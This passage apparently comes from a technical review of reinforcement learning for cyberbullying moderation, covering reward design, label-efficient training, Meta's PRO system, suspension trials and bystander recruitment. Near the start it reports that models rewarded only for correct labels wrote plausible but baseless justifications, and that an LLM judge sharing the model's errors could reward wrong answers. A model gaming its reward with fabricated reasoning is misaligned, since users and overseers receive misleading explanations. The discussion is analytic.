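When the reward depended only on whether the verdict was correct, performance soon stopped improving. The model's reasoning also shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, because the training didn't reward it, and by the end the model wrote little more than "true" or "false".

The shrinkage also made the rate of factual errors appear to fall during training, largely because shorter answers contain fewer statements that can be wrong. Starting from a model that had already learned from worked examples preserved the reasoning, but the model then more often produced plausible arguments that fitted the correct label without a basis in the content or the rules. Such an argument would be worse than none in a notice telling a user why the platform removed a post.

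The researchers' remedy was a reward with four parts:

$$R = \tfrac14\big(R_{\text{label}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{length}} + R_{\text{reasoning}}\big)$$

The format part checks that the answer has the required structure, and the length part favours answers within a target range. For the reasoning part, another language model or a human annotator checks whether the argument meets a list of criteria, such as applying the platform's rules correctly.

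The F1 scores below show the effect on Task1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high. Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B are small language models.

| Model | Label and format | Length added | Reasoning also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

For Qwen3 8B, the reward for length made no difference, and the whole gain, from 0.49 to 0.61, came with the reward for reasoning. The uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap slightly (0.41–0.58 and 0.51–0.71), but the second model improved by about as much, so the gain is probably real. Even after this gain, 46% of Qwen3 8B's flags were wrong.

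Because the four parts of the reward have equal weight, an answer with the wrong verdict could still earn three quarters of the maximum. It would have to convince the judge that grades its reasoning, which should be difficult, but a judge that makes the same mistakes as the model could accept it. For example, if both mistook "Saved you a seat!" for a friendly message, a well-argued wrong answer would score highly.

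Other projects reward length differently. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) penalises reasoning below a minimum length but gives no extra reward for exceeding it, so that the model doesn't learn to ramble. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which screens messages to and from AI systems, rewards short reasoning when the verdict is right and allows long reasoning when it is wrong. Length is evidently a rough measure of quality, and rewarding it is useful mainly for preventing a specific failure, such as rambling or reasoning too little.

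The four-part reward may not always be necessary. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) trains a model to summarise content for moderation, rewards it only for the right verdict, and keeps the penalty for drifting that Liu and colleagues switched off. This was enough to keep the summaries accurate and readable. The penalty may explain the difference, or it may be that the verdict there depends on the summary, so a summary that left out important details would lose reward.

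### Learning from a few dozen examples

Expert labels are scarce. Liu and colleagues report that Meta usually needs several months to go from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand. In their tests, reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat supervised training on tens of thousands.

The researchers then reduced the number of examples further, from 677 to 61. Before training, they had Qwen3 8B judge each example six times, with varying amounts of randomness, and kept only those on which its verdicts disagreed. Training on these gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set and 0.79 for the examples that the model had always judged correctly.

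The advantage formula helps to explain this result. When all the model's answers to an example give the same label, they earn the same label reward, so that reward doesn't favour any answer over the others. This happened with most of the 677 examples, so the model learned little from them about which label to choose.

The three groups of examples (disagreement, always right and always wrong) add up to 703 instead of 677, so at least one count is wrong. The same model scored 0.61 on the same task in the experiment on rewards, so the two experiments presumably used different test data or settings.

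Finding the disagreements requires no labels, so a platform could run the model several times on unlabelled conversations and send experts only those on which its answers differ. This would be especially valuable for bullying, because labelling a whole conversation takes a long time.

However, the same filter also removes the cases that the model always gets wrong. Liu and colleagues found that removing these did no harm on their task and suggest that such cases make training unstable. In bullying, they are likely to include exclusion, private jokes and false friendliness, which a detector most needs to learn. *BLM-Guard* (2026), a system for moderating advertisements, instead deliberately collects examples on which the model fails every time. For a bullying detector, it would be safer to keep such cases and teach them by supervised training, which doesn't require the model to produce the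 right answer first.

Training with fewer labels also takes more computation. With eight answers per case, the model for Task1 caught 17% of violations at a threshold where 90% of its flags were right. With 64 answers it caught 65%, but with 128 it caught only 55%. Larger groups of answers give a steadier average and are more likely to include at least one right answer. If the model recognises a certain kind of bullying only once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight contains a right answer about 8% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47%.

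### All-or-nothing confidence

A model that reasons before its verdict tends to give scores close to 0 or 1. Its reasoning has usually reached a conclusion before it writes the verdict, so the probability of the final word is a poor measure of how doubtful the case was. With the thresholds from the example of the four responses, a platform would then nearly always do nothing or suspend the account, rather than use the warning or the restriction.

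One remedy is to have the model reason about the case several times and average the scores:

$$P(y \mid q) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(y \mid r_i, q)$$

Here $q$ is the case, $y$ the verdict and $r_i$ the $i$-th line of reasoning. Suppose the model scores Jonas's comments five times, giving 0.98 three times and 0.02 twice. The average is about 0.6, which leads to a restriction, while a single attempt would have led to either a suspension or no action. On Task2, averaging raised the share of violations caught at 90% precision by three to five percentage points, and using more than about four attempts added little.

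The other remedy is to have the model give a first verdict, answer narrower questions about the evidence, and then give a final verdict, whose score the system uses. On Task3, this raised the share of violations caught at 90% precision from 5% to 59%. The improvement is much larger than that from averaging, but the tasks differ, so it doesn't show that this method is better in general.

Neither remedy supplies missing information. If the recogniser has no information about the lunch table, all five attempts may classify Jonas as friendly, and their average will indicate high confidence in the wrong answer. A platform therefore has to compare the scores with the results of human review separately for different groups of users, because a model that is accurate on average can still misclassify one group's slang.

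### What reinforcement learning adds when the label is known

Before language models, a few researchers trained ordinary classifiers with rewards, but the approach remained marginal. Yi and Zubiaga's table of methods has fifteen references for support vector machines, an older type of statistical classifier, and one for reinforcement learning. A thesis from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, *Detecting Toxicity in a Diverse Online Conversation Using Reinforcement Learning*, reports that its method was competitive with the usual ones and took less computation, a modest gain for a more complicated method.

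There is a mathematical reason to expect little from it. If experts have labelled a case, the designers already know the reward for every possible verdict, so the model has nothing to find out by exploration. Let $\pi(y^* \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to the right label $y^*$ in case $x$. Training with a reward of 1 or 0 increases this probability, while supervised training usually increases its logarithm. The gradients, which determine how the model's parameters change, are related by

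$$\nabla \pi(y^* \mid x) = \pi(y^* \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x)$$

If the model gives the right label a probability of only 0.01, the update from the reward is a hundredth the size of the supervised update. Learning from rewards is therefore slowest on the cases the model gets most badly wrong. Supervised training is the better default for a classifier that outputs only a label.

When a model writes out its reasoning, the experts' label covers only the verdict, so the model can usefully try several lines of reasoning and keep those that lead to the right one. Kmainasi and colleagues measured how much this helps with hateful and propagandistic memes. They first trained a model on labels, explanations and step-by-step reasoning written by a stronger model, then continued with GRPO. The second stage raised the average F1 across categories from 0.78 to 0.80 on English hateful memes and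 from 0.54 to about 0.60 on Arabic propaganda memes. Ordinary classifiers still labelled a larger share of the Arabic memes correctly.

These gains are real but moderate, and hateful memes are single items aimed at groups. By late 2026 researchers had used GRPO for memes, advertisements and messages to AI systems, but apparently not to train a model specifically to detect bullying.

In Liu and colleagues' tests on Task2, the share of correct single answers rose from 72% to 82% after reinforcement learning. Their comparison of repeated attempts suggests that the training mostly made the model more consistent in choosing answers it could already produce. Such training would help with conversations in which a model detects bullying on only some attempts, but would do little for those in which it never does.

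### When to judge an unfolding conversation

A live conversation has no obvious end, so the recogniser also has to decide when to stop reading and make a judgement. Waiting for more messages provides more context but leaves the target exposed to any bullying for longer. Reinforcement learning suits this decision better than it suits labelling, because each choice to wait changes the information available for the next decision.

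Alsoubai, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness Matters*, built a two-level system for this purpose. They used private Instagram conversations donated by 194 people aged 13 to 21. The participants had marked 2,760 of their 23,089 conversations as unsafe and rated some of the messages in them as low, medium or high risk. The researchers combined medium and high risk into one class and put all other messages, including unrated ones, in a "safe" class. Some of the "safe" messages may therefore be ones the participants skipped.

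At the first level, an agent goes through a conversation message by message. Its state consists of numerical representations of the messages' text, with no information about age or relationships. After each step it can continue reading, or stop and pass what it has read to the second level, where a classifier decides whether the conversation has high or low priority. The agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the values $Q(s,a)$, and its reward is

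$$r = \begin{cases} \delta & \text{for continuing when the risk is low} \\ -\delta & \text{for continuing when there is a high-risk message} \\ \log M & \text{for stopping when there is a high-risk message} \\ -K & \text{for stopping when the risk is low} \end{cases}$$

where $\delta$ is a small amount, $K$ is a penalty, and $M$ is the number of correct stops so far. The small reward for continuing reflects how rare high-risk messages are: about 0.8% of those in the unsafe conversations.

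The term $\log M$ oddly gives a larger reward for each successive correct stop. The first earns $\log 1 = 0$ and the tenth about 2.3, although the tenth young person doesn't need help more than the first. The researchers chose the logarithm to keep the agent learning with diminishing returns. A fixed reward for each correct stop, reduced slightly for every message of delay, would reflect the purpose more directly.

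The table gives the results for one type of classifier, depending on what it read. Precision and recall refer to the high-risk class.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Up to the agent's stopping point | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Up to a random stopping point | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Single messages | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

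In a simulation, using the agent instead of whole conversations cut the delay from more than two hours to about 16 minutes. The comparison with random stopping is more informative, because the random excerpts had a similar length and mix of risk levels. The agent had evidently learned something about where to stop. In some conversations it stopped around 16 hours before the risky message, so the classifier labelled them without that message.

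The results don't include a comparison with a simple fixed rule, such as running the classifier after every tenth message, so it is unclear whether a platform needs reinforcement learning for this. The system also learned only from conversations that participants had already marked as unsafe, about 12% of the total. Among ordinary conversations, false alarms would make up a larger share of its flags. The risk ratings cover sexual solicitation and other dangers as well as harassment, and the researchers left separating these types for later work.

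Alsoubai and colleagues suggest matching the speed of a judgement to its consequences. A quick, less certain judgement is acceptable for offering support to a possible target or asking a sender to reconsider, but removing content or banning someone requires a slower, more certain one. The recogniser could alert the platform to Lena's situation after a few of Jonas's comments, then process more comments before giving a probability high enough to suspend him.

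## Choosing a response to a suspected bully

The invented losses in the earlier table are based on a warning preventing 20% of the harm from a bullying account and a suspension preventing 90%. Field studies suggest that real responses change people's later behaviour much less. Nearly all of these studies count offensive, hateful or rule-breaking posts in general, so they are better evidence of how people react to a platform's response than of how much the response helps a target.

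### Prompts and warnings

A platform can intervene before the user sends a message. *Cyberbullying Intervention Based on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Huang, Inkpen and colleagues, 2018) describes an interface that tells people how others might feel about their wording while they can still change it. Twitter tested a similar prompt in a randomized trial in early 2021, reported in *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021). The trial enrolled 219,052 users when they tried to send a reply that a classifier scored as offensive. Half saw a prompt that let them edit, delete or send the reply.

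Over six weeks, users in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies and the others 6.20, a reduction of 6.4%. The total number of replies did not change measurably. People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. Of 100 revisions the researchers read, 37 were milder than the original, 3 were worse and 60 were just as offensive, including 18 that only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks.

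The prompt became less effective each time the same person saw it, but frequent and occasional offenders were equally likely (11%) to cancel their first prompted reply. The prompted group also had 12.9% fewer people who wrote five or more offensive replies during the trial.

A prompt adds only one tap for an innocent user, so a platform can use it when the recogniser's confidence is low. However, Twitter's classifier assessed only the wording, so a similar classifier would prompt Lena rather than Jonas. Katsaros and colleagues acknowledge that someone replying in self-defence may see the prompt as an unfair obstacle.

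Warnings come after the offence. In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues identified 4,327 Twitter users who regularly used hateful words and followed someone whom Twitter had just suspended. They sent most of these users a public tweet, from accounts with about 100 followers, warning that they might be suspended next. Over the following week, the hateful share of the warned users' tweets fell by 0.7 percentage points, about a tenth of its 7% average. The researchers found no effect over a month.

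None of the six versions of the warning made people more hateful. But the warnings all came from strangers, and one from the platform might deter more people or provoke more resentment. In bullying cases, a warning can also reveal who complained, a risk the experiment could not measure. If Jonas gets a warning an hour after Lena reports him, he can easily guess that it was her.

### Hiding and removing posts

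Platforms often hide borderline comments or show them to fewer people, usually without telling the author. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomized trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. The first filter acted after a user reported a comment, which was often too late, and cut views of offensive comments by only 12%. The second scored posts as soon as they appeared and cut views of offensive posts by 95%. In both trials, people visited the site and posted about as much as before, and the amount of offensive content they wrote did not fall.

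These trials randomized readers. They show that people who see less offensive content don't become politer, but they don't measure how commenters react when a platform hides their comments. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) measures this on Facebook, using 412 million comments by American adults. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, and above a higher one it deleted them and warned the commenter.

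Comments just below and just above a threshold are almost alike but usually get different responses, so comparing what happens after each comes close to a randomized trial. This method is called regression discontinuity. Commenters just below the threshold had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted in the following week. First-time offenders whose comment was deleted had about 0.12 fewer, so deletion roughly halved their rule-breaking. The effect lasted at least four weeks, although the offenders' overall commenting recovered.

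Deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other people in the same thread when the thread had 20 or fewer comments at the time. It had no clear effect in longer threads. This fits with deleting the canteen clip on the first evening, before many people have responded.

Hiding comments had no measurable effect on their authors or threads, possibly because the authors got no warning to react to. The warning may explain most of the effect of deletion, since the two always came together. The method measures effects only near the thresholds, so it can't show what happens when Facebook deletes a much milder or much worse comment. Hiding can still protect a target by reducing the audience, even if it doesn't change the bully's behavior.

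Simple before-and-after comparisons tend to make removal look better than it is. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) examined the Reddit community ChangeMyView. After moderators removed a comment, its author broke fewer rules, used less toxic language and took part more.

The researchers also used a stricter method, which relies on differences in how long moderators take to step in. Only the drop in rule-breaking remained under this method.

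The sender and wording of a removal notice may matter too. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) studied 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Users notified by a bot were more likely to keep posting without further violations than users notified by a human moderator's account or a shared team account. Notices from team accounts were associated with the sharpest drops in posting. Longer explanations and direct personal address were associated with less resistance in routine cases, but could backfire after serious violations, where appeals to the community's welfare worked better.

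These are correlations, and bots probably handle different cases from human moderators. The researchers tested 480 combinations of wording and circumstances, and 33 remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The results are a good source of wordings to try in an experiment, but too weak to justify choosing one for bullies.

### Suspensions

The best evidence on suspensions comes from Roblox, a gaming platform popular with teenagers. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) reports two trials from summer 2024 that randomized the length of suspensions. Participants were at least 13, and every case began with a user's report. The platform excluded extremely serious violations. Bullying was among the possible violations, but the paper doesn't give separate results for it.

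| | First violation in a month | Second violation in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 511,304 | 262,745 |
| Suspensions compared | 1 day and 1 hour | 3 days and 1 day |
| Reoffended after the shorter one | 27% | 47% |
| Relative change with the longer one | −6.7% | −8.1% |
| Relative change after three weeks | −3.1% | −4.6% |

Suspending 1,000 first-time or occasional offenders for a day instead of an hour meant that about 18 fewer of them reoffended, but it added 23,000 hours of suspension. Whether the longer suspension is justified depends on how much harm those 18 people would have done and how many of the 1,000 were innocent.

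The longer suspension reduced reoffending by 12.6% among users with no earlier violation on record, but by only 4.4% among those with five or more. Many users also got around the suspension by switching to another account. After the shorter suspension had ended but while the one-day suspension was still running, the reoffence rate was 33% lower in the one-day group than in the other. It would have been 100% lower if nobody had switched accounts.

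The evidence for lasting deterrence is weaker than it appears from the three-week figures. Gleason and colleagues count offences from the start of the suspension, so people with longer suspensions have less time to reoffend. Part of the remaining difference may reflect the days they were locked out. Roblox has nevertheless used the findings in its suspension policies, according to Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior*.

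Observational studies are less encouraging. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) found that, in one online community, blocks of more than a day were no better at preventing further offences than shorter ones. However, 30% of the people with long blocks left within a month, compared with 24% of those with short blocks. Moderators may have given longer blocks to people who were more likely to reoffend, which would hide a deterrent effect. *I'll be back* (2021) found that restored Twitter accounts had a similar tone before and after suspension.

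Harsher measures can also make some people behave worse. Gleason and colleagues cite a study which found that after Reddit closed 2,000 communities, 15.6% of the participants left the site, but 5% became more toxic. The main argument for choosing responses case by case is that an average effect can hide people for whom the response was a mistake.

### How Predictive Response Optimization chooses

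Most platforms choose responses by fixed rules. *Predictive Response Optimization*, which a team at Meta published in February 2025, gives YouTube and Facebook as examples. YouTube removed a channel after three strikes within 90 days. Facebook started with a warning, then restricted individual features, and eventually blocked posting for longer and longer periods. Such rules depend on how often someone has offended, but not on which response is likely to work on that person.

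The paper's system, PRO, predicts the consequences of each possible response and chooses one response. Meta used it against scraping. On Instagram it had nine options: doing nothing, disabling the account temporarily, showing a warning, sending a code by text message, showing a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that is easy for people and hard for programs), and four ways of making the user log in again or recover the account. On Facebook it had six of these.

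PRO used three metrics for each account. Active days and days with a bug report were proxies for harm to users. The number of scraping requests, weighted by how much personal information each returned, was a proxy for abuse.

PRO has a separate predictive model for every pair of a metric and an action, so Instagram needed 27. One predicts how many scraping requests an account will make if it gets a CAPTCHA. This model is a linear formula based on features such as the account's age, its recent activity and the actions Meta has already taken against it. It learns only from accounts that received a CAPTCHA.

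Each model produces an expected value, $\mu_{jk}(x)$, and a variance, $\sigma_{jk}^2(x)$, for metric $j$ after action $k$ on an account with features $x$. The variance describes how uncertain the prediction is. PRO combines the metrics with the weights $w_j$ from the reward, which gives a probability distribution for the total loss from each action:

$$L_k \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\sum_j w_j\,\mu_{jk}(x),\ \sum_j w_j^2\,\sigma_{jk}^2(x)\Big)$$

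PRO chooses an action by Thompson sampling. It draws one random value from each action's distribution and takes the action with the lowest draw. Draws for uncertain actions vary widely, so PRO sometimes picks one even if its expected loss is higher. If PRO always took the action with the lowest expected loss, it might never retry an action that did badly by chance in its first few cases.

Suppose a familiar action has an expected loss of 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a new one has an expected loss of 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1.0. The new action has the lower sampled loss in about 32% of draws. If more data leave its expected loss at 5.5 but reduce its standard deviation to 0.1, that share falls to about 6%, so exploration declines without a preset schedule.

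The variance is also larger for accounts unlike those in the training data, so unusual users are more likely to get an experimental response. In scraping cases, this might mean an unnecessary CAPTCHA. But teenagers who write in a rare language or dialect, and the people who bully them, could get less reliable decisions than everyone else.

Meta retrains the models every day on new outcomes, with recent data making up most of the training set. A controller then resets the weights. It tests many sets of weights close to the current ones on a random sample of the previous day's accounts, using the models to predict which actions PRO would choose with each set and what the results would be. It keeps the set with the least predicted abuse among those that stay within the budgets. The method assumes that tomorrow's accounts will resemble yesterday's. Because the weights are separate from the models,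 engineers can also change them immediately, without retraining.

### The trials on Instagram and Facebook

In 2023, Meta compared PRO with its existing rules in two randomized trials on accounts that at least one detector had flagged for automated activity. Each Instagram group had about 546,000 accounts and each Facebook group about 495,000. The results are averages per account over 14 days.

| Metric | Existing rules | PRO | Change | p-value |
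|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: weighted scraping requests | 16,700 | 6,830 | −59.2% | below 0.01 |
| Instagram: days active | 2.94 | 2.98 | +1.4% | below 0.01 |
| Instagram: bug reports per 1,000 accounts | 2.50 | 2.80 | +12.0% | 0.089 |
| Facebook: weighted scraping requests | 3,540 | 3,380 | −4.5% | 0.040 |
| Facebook: days active | 3.26 | 3.25 | −0.4% | 0.078 |
| Facebook: bug reports per 1,000 accounts | 1.20 | 0.96 | −20.2% | 0.163 |

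The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if PRO and the old rules were equally good. The rise in bug reports on Instagram could be due to chance, or PRO could have annoyed more innocent people.

The gap between the two platforms is large because PRO had much more room to improve results on Instagram, where Meta's engineers had also spent more time tuning it. Instagram's old rule disabled an account if any detector's score was high enough and otherwise did nothing. Facebook's rules also used the account's age, a general abuse score and any recent account recovery, and they could apply a milder response.

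The Instagram trial compared a system with nine options to a rule with two, so it can't separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of having more options. A sensible handwritten rule with all nine options might have achieved much of the 59%. The 4.5% on Facebook is probably the better guide to how much learning adds when the existing rules are already reasonable.

### How PRO responded to changes

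The paper also describes five occasions when Meta or the scrapers changed something. In the first, PRO was too harsh on people who used Instagram's mobile website, so engineers added these users' active days as a new cost. Active days on the mobile site were 68% higher in a week after the change than in the week before, and scraping was 12% lower. There was no control group, so other changes during those weeks may have contributed. The paper's introduction describes the 68% as a fall in the number of users leaving, which is a different quantity.

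The second change had a proper control group, with about 1.28 million accounts in each group. Engineers added the price of text messages to the costs, and PRO cut spending on them by 80% with no significant change in scraping. It had evidently been sending codes to many accounts for which a free response would have worked just as well.

The third was a new action on Facebook that logged an account out everywhere and then allowed only one device at a time. For about a month, how much PRO used the action varied widely, and results were worse than without it. After that, automated requests fell by 3.0%, and the time people spent on Facebook did not change significantly. A month of poor choices is tolerable for scraping, but if the new action were a response to bullying, some targets would be less protected during that month than under the old rules.

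The fourth was a bug in a check that asked people to upload photos of their face. Some users could not complete the check, and their activity dropped. Daily retraining incorporated this drop, and PRO stopped using the check within two days of the bug's appearance, without any instruction from engineers. This is the most persuasive example of the system's value, although dropping an action does not help people who are already stuck.

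The fifth response was a warning that Instagram users had to acknowledge before continuing. In a trial in spring 2023, adding it reduced scraping by 15%, and PRO chose it 13% of the time. A month later PRO chose it 4% of the time, because some scrapers had learned to get past the warning and resumed almost immediately. Overall scraping kept falling, so PRO had presumably switched to other responses that still worked.

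### From scraping to bullying

The most serious obstacle to using PRO against bullying is that its models leave out the effects of its actions on other accounts. If Jonas's friends retaliated for his suspension by sending messages to Lena, those messages would appear in the friends' records, and the models could not connect them to the suspension.

A count of all the hostile contact Lena receives would include the retaliation. But if the platform acts against Jonas and the eleven classmates at the same time, all twelve records will show the same improvement, and the models can't separate the effects of the individual actions. The platform could instead choose one response for the whole episode. With four possible actions for each of twelve people, there are almost 17 million combinations, so designers would have to give the agent a short list of options, such as deleting the clips and warning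 everyone, or restricting only the most active participants.

Unlike humiliation, scraping can also be counted, because the platform logs every request and security analysts can write rules that identify scraping, for instance by the name of the software that sent the request. PRO detected the faulty face check quickly because people's activity fell at once. Finding out whether bullying has stopped may take weeks, and until then daily retraining would have little new to learn from.

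PRO's milder actions work partly because they separate people from programs. An innocent person who gets a CAPTCHA solves it and carries on, while many scrapers fail. Jonas would pass any such test, because he is a real person using his own account. The field trials found mostly small effects for the remaining mild responses, which are prompts, warnings and short restrictions. Even an agent that chooses the best response for each person is limited by how well the available responses work.

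Mistakes about innocent people would also be more common. Meta reports that the detectors in its trials were right more than 90% of the time. At exactly 90%, about 54,600 accounts in each Instagram group would have belonged to people who weren't scraping. The average number of active days could hide serious harm to these people, because it includes the scrapers. If every innocent user had lost a full day of access under PRO compared with the old rules, the average would still have risen by about 0.04 days, as it did, provided the scrapers were active for 0.16 days more. Nothing suggests that this happened.

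Bullying detectors are far less precise. In Lu and colleagues' test on teenagers' private messages, more than four in five flags were wrong, so a trial that varied the response to such flags would mostly experiment on innocent people.

A small average change can also include a large change for a small group. On Facebook, average active days fell by 0.43%, which was not statistically significant. If the whole decline had come from 1% of accounts that had been as active as the rest, those accounts would have lost 43% of their active days. Engineers can correct such a problem with a separate metric, as on the mobile website, but only after they notice the group.

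None of the studies described here reports a live system that uses reinforcement learning to choose responses to bullying or harassment. Meta's team calls applying PRO to other kinds of abuse an open area of research. Tessa and colleagues tested their platform-wide method of choosing responses only in simulation, where it used severe measures more selectively than the alternatives and recovered better from a sudden surge of harmful content. A platform could be running such a system without having published anything about it. Meta, for example, was already experimenting with PRO in March 2023, almost two years before the paper appeared.

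A first trial against bullying could be much narrower than PRO. Human moderators would decide whether someone had bullied another user, and the agent would choose only the wording of the notice or whether a restriction lasts one day or three. The platform would already consider every option acceptable, so exploration would expose nobody to an unreasonable response. The Roblox results suggest that the agent's inputs should include the offender's history.

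## Acting through targets and bystanders

A platform can also respond without acting on the suspected bully's account, by recruiting bystanders to support the target, hiding the abuse from only the target, or posting a reply to it. These responses don't remove anyone's speech, so acting on a mistaken flag in these ways usually does less damage than wrongly suspending someone. However, the target and the bystanders have to do much of the work of dealing with the abuse.

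### Choosing whom to recruit

Yan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Algorithm Based on Reverse Sampling Technique*, treat recruiting bystanders as an optimisation problem. Hostility starts with a known set of users and may draw in others through the network. The platform can recruit only a limited number of people, so it tries to choose those who will keep the most users from joining in.

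Researchers usually describe the spread of bullying with the independent cascade model. Every user is either active, meaning they take part in the bullying, or inactive. If there is an arrow from user $u$ to user $v$, then $u$ gets one chance to activate $v$, in the time step after $u$ becomes active, and succeeds with probability $p_{uv}$. Active users stay active, and the process ends when a step activates nobody new.

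Suppose hostility passes from $b$ to $x$ with probability 0.6, and from $x$ to $y$ and to $z$ with probability 0.5 each. In Lena's case, $b$ could be Jonas, $x$ a close friend of his, and $y$ and $z$ two classmates who copy the friend. The expected number of people drawn in is

$$0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.2$$

If a recruit never joins in or passes hostility on, recruiting $x$ prevents all 1.2 expected cases, while recruiting $y$ prevents only 0.3. Recruiting both $y$ and $z$ prevents 0.6, half as many as recruiting $x$ alone.

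Real networks have too many possible groups to check them all. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five people out of 1,000, and calculating the exact spread is intractable even for one group. Classical algorithms therefore add one person at a time, always the one who would increase the spread most. They estimate this increase by reverse sampling, which repeatedly picks a random user and traces back who could have influenced that user in a simulated cascade. People who appear in many of these traces are good recruits. In the example, $x$ lies on the path to both $y$ and $z$.

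When the aim is to spread a message as widely as possible, this greedy method is guaranteed to achieve about 63% of the best possible result. The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, where a given person adds less as the algorithm chooses more people before them. Blocking hostility can violate this condition. Suppose hostility is certain to reach $y$ through either of two friends. Recruiting one friend leaves $y$ exposed through the other, but recruiting both also protects $y$, so the second recruit adds more than the first.

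Several recent blocking algorithms use no learning. In *Time-Critical Adversarial Influence Blocking Maximization* (2025), the platform has a deadline, and a tie-breaking rule applies when support and hostility reach someone simultaneously. Fang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Fair Influence Blocking Maximization via Approximately Monotonic Submodular Optimization*, point out that existing methods maximise the total effect and overlook fairness between communities. Such a method could send every recruit to a large, well-connected year group and none to a target with three friends. Their alternative adds fairness to the objective while roughly preserving diminishing returns, so a fast greedy search still works.

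### Training an agent to choose

Reinforcement learning replaces the repeated sampling with an estimate that the agent learns in advance. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2022) explain the mechanics in detail in *ToupleGDD*, although their system solves the opposite problem. It picks people who will spread a message as far as possible, for instance to decide who should get free samples of a product.

The agent builds its list one person at a time. Its state is the set $S$ of people it has chosen so far, and its action is to add a person $u$. If $\sigma(S)$ is the expected number of people whom the set $S$ eventually reaches, the reward is the increase from adding $u$:

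$$r(S,u) = \sigma(S \cup \{u\}) - \sigma(S)$$

The rewards add up to the reach of the final set. For blocking, one could replace $\sigma(S)$ with the expected number of users whom the recruits keep out of the bullying. In the example, choosing $y$ first would earn 0.3 and adding $x$ would earn another 0.9. Choosing $x$ first would earn 1.2, and $y$ would then add nothing. Both orders total 1.2, but an agent that can recruit only one person has to learn to start with $x$.

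To estimate these values, the agent needs a description of each user's position in the network. ToupleGDD produces this with a graph neural network, which gives each user a set of numbers and repeatedly updates them using the neighbours' numbers. After three rounds, a user's numbers contain information from people up to three steps away. These numbers represent how likely the user is to be active already, how strongly the user influences others, and how easily others influence the user.

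A second component, a double deep Q-network, learns how much each candidate would add, including the value of later choices. An ordinary deep Q-network tends to overestimate this value, because the candidate with the highest estimate is often one whose estimate is too high. The usual remedy is to pick the next candidate with one network and estimate its value with another. ToupleGDD keeps a second network that it updates only occasionally, but the paper's formula uses this network for both jobs, as an ordinary deep Q-network does. The formula may therefore simplify what the program does.

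Chen and colleagues trained the agent to choose five people in each of 15 random networks of 15 to 50 users. They then tested it on real networks of up to 1.1 million users, where it chose 10 to 50 people. It reached almost as many users as IMM, a classical sampling algorithm, and on some networks it did better than OPIM-C, another sampling algorithm and the fastest method in the comparison. The agent transferred from small networks to much larger ones more reliably than earlier learned methods, but it had no clear advantage over the best algorithm that doesn't use learning.

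The researchers also compared two ways of using the trained agent. It could recalculate all its estimates after choosing each user, or calculate them once and choose the 50 users with the highest estimates. On a network of 76,000 users, recalculating took 76 seconds and reached an average of 11,771 people, while the single calculation took about 1.5 seconds and reached 11,758. The second method only ranks the users, so planning a sequence of choices evidently matters little here.

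In 2023, two of ToupleGDD's developers, Tiantian Chen and Weili Wu, and a colleague presented a version for cyberbullying. Wu had also worked on the 2021 recruiting problem. The abstract reports that the new version combines a dynamic graph neural network with a double deep Q-network, and that it outperformed the comparison methods on realistic data even after training on small random networks. Its state, actions and reward have to be inferred. The state and actions are probably the same as ToupleGDD's, with a reward for the users it protects instead of the users it reaches. The result would be more convincing if the comparison methods included a strong sampling algorithm, because ToupleGDD only roughly matched one.

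### Does bullying spread like this?

The recruiting model assumes that bullying passes from one user to the next. Qiu, Squicciarini and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Behavioral Deviance via User Behavior Control*, found that users of a social network were more likely to post bullying messages if their neighbours did. Contagion could explain this, but the same pattern would appear if aggressive people made friends with each other, or if a quarrel at school provoked several of them at once. If $y$ and $z$ merely resemble $x$, recruiting $x$ will not stop them from joining in.

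The problem is greater in *From Perpetrators' Digital Footprints to Behavioral Communities* (2026), a study of cyberbullying in Bengali. It links users who behave similarly and then treats those links as channels of influence, so two people who have never read each other's posts could appear to influence one another.

A randomized trial in Nigeria provides better evidence that people's surroundings matter. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Fraiberger, 2026) describes a 20-week campaign on X that randomly assigned 73,136 users who had engaged with ethnic hate to receive videos from celebrities. The campaign reduced hate content by 2.5% to 5.5%, and about three quarters of the reduction persisted over the next four months. When the videos reached a larger share of a user's audience, that user's hateful posts also got fewer reposts, even from people who had not received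 a video. For the most exposed accounts, hateful reposts fell by more than half.

This supports the idea of reducing the spread of abuse through its audience. But the campaign used professionally made videos to reach many people at once, and it dealt with hatred of ethnic groups. A message to five teenagers about one classmate might work differently.

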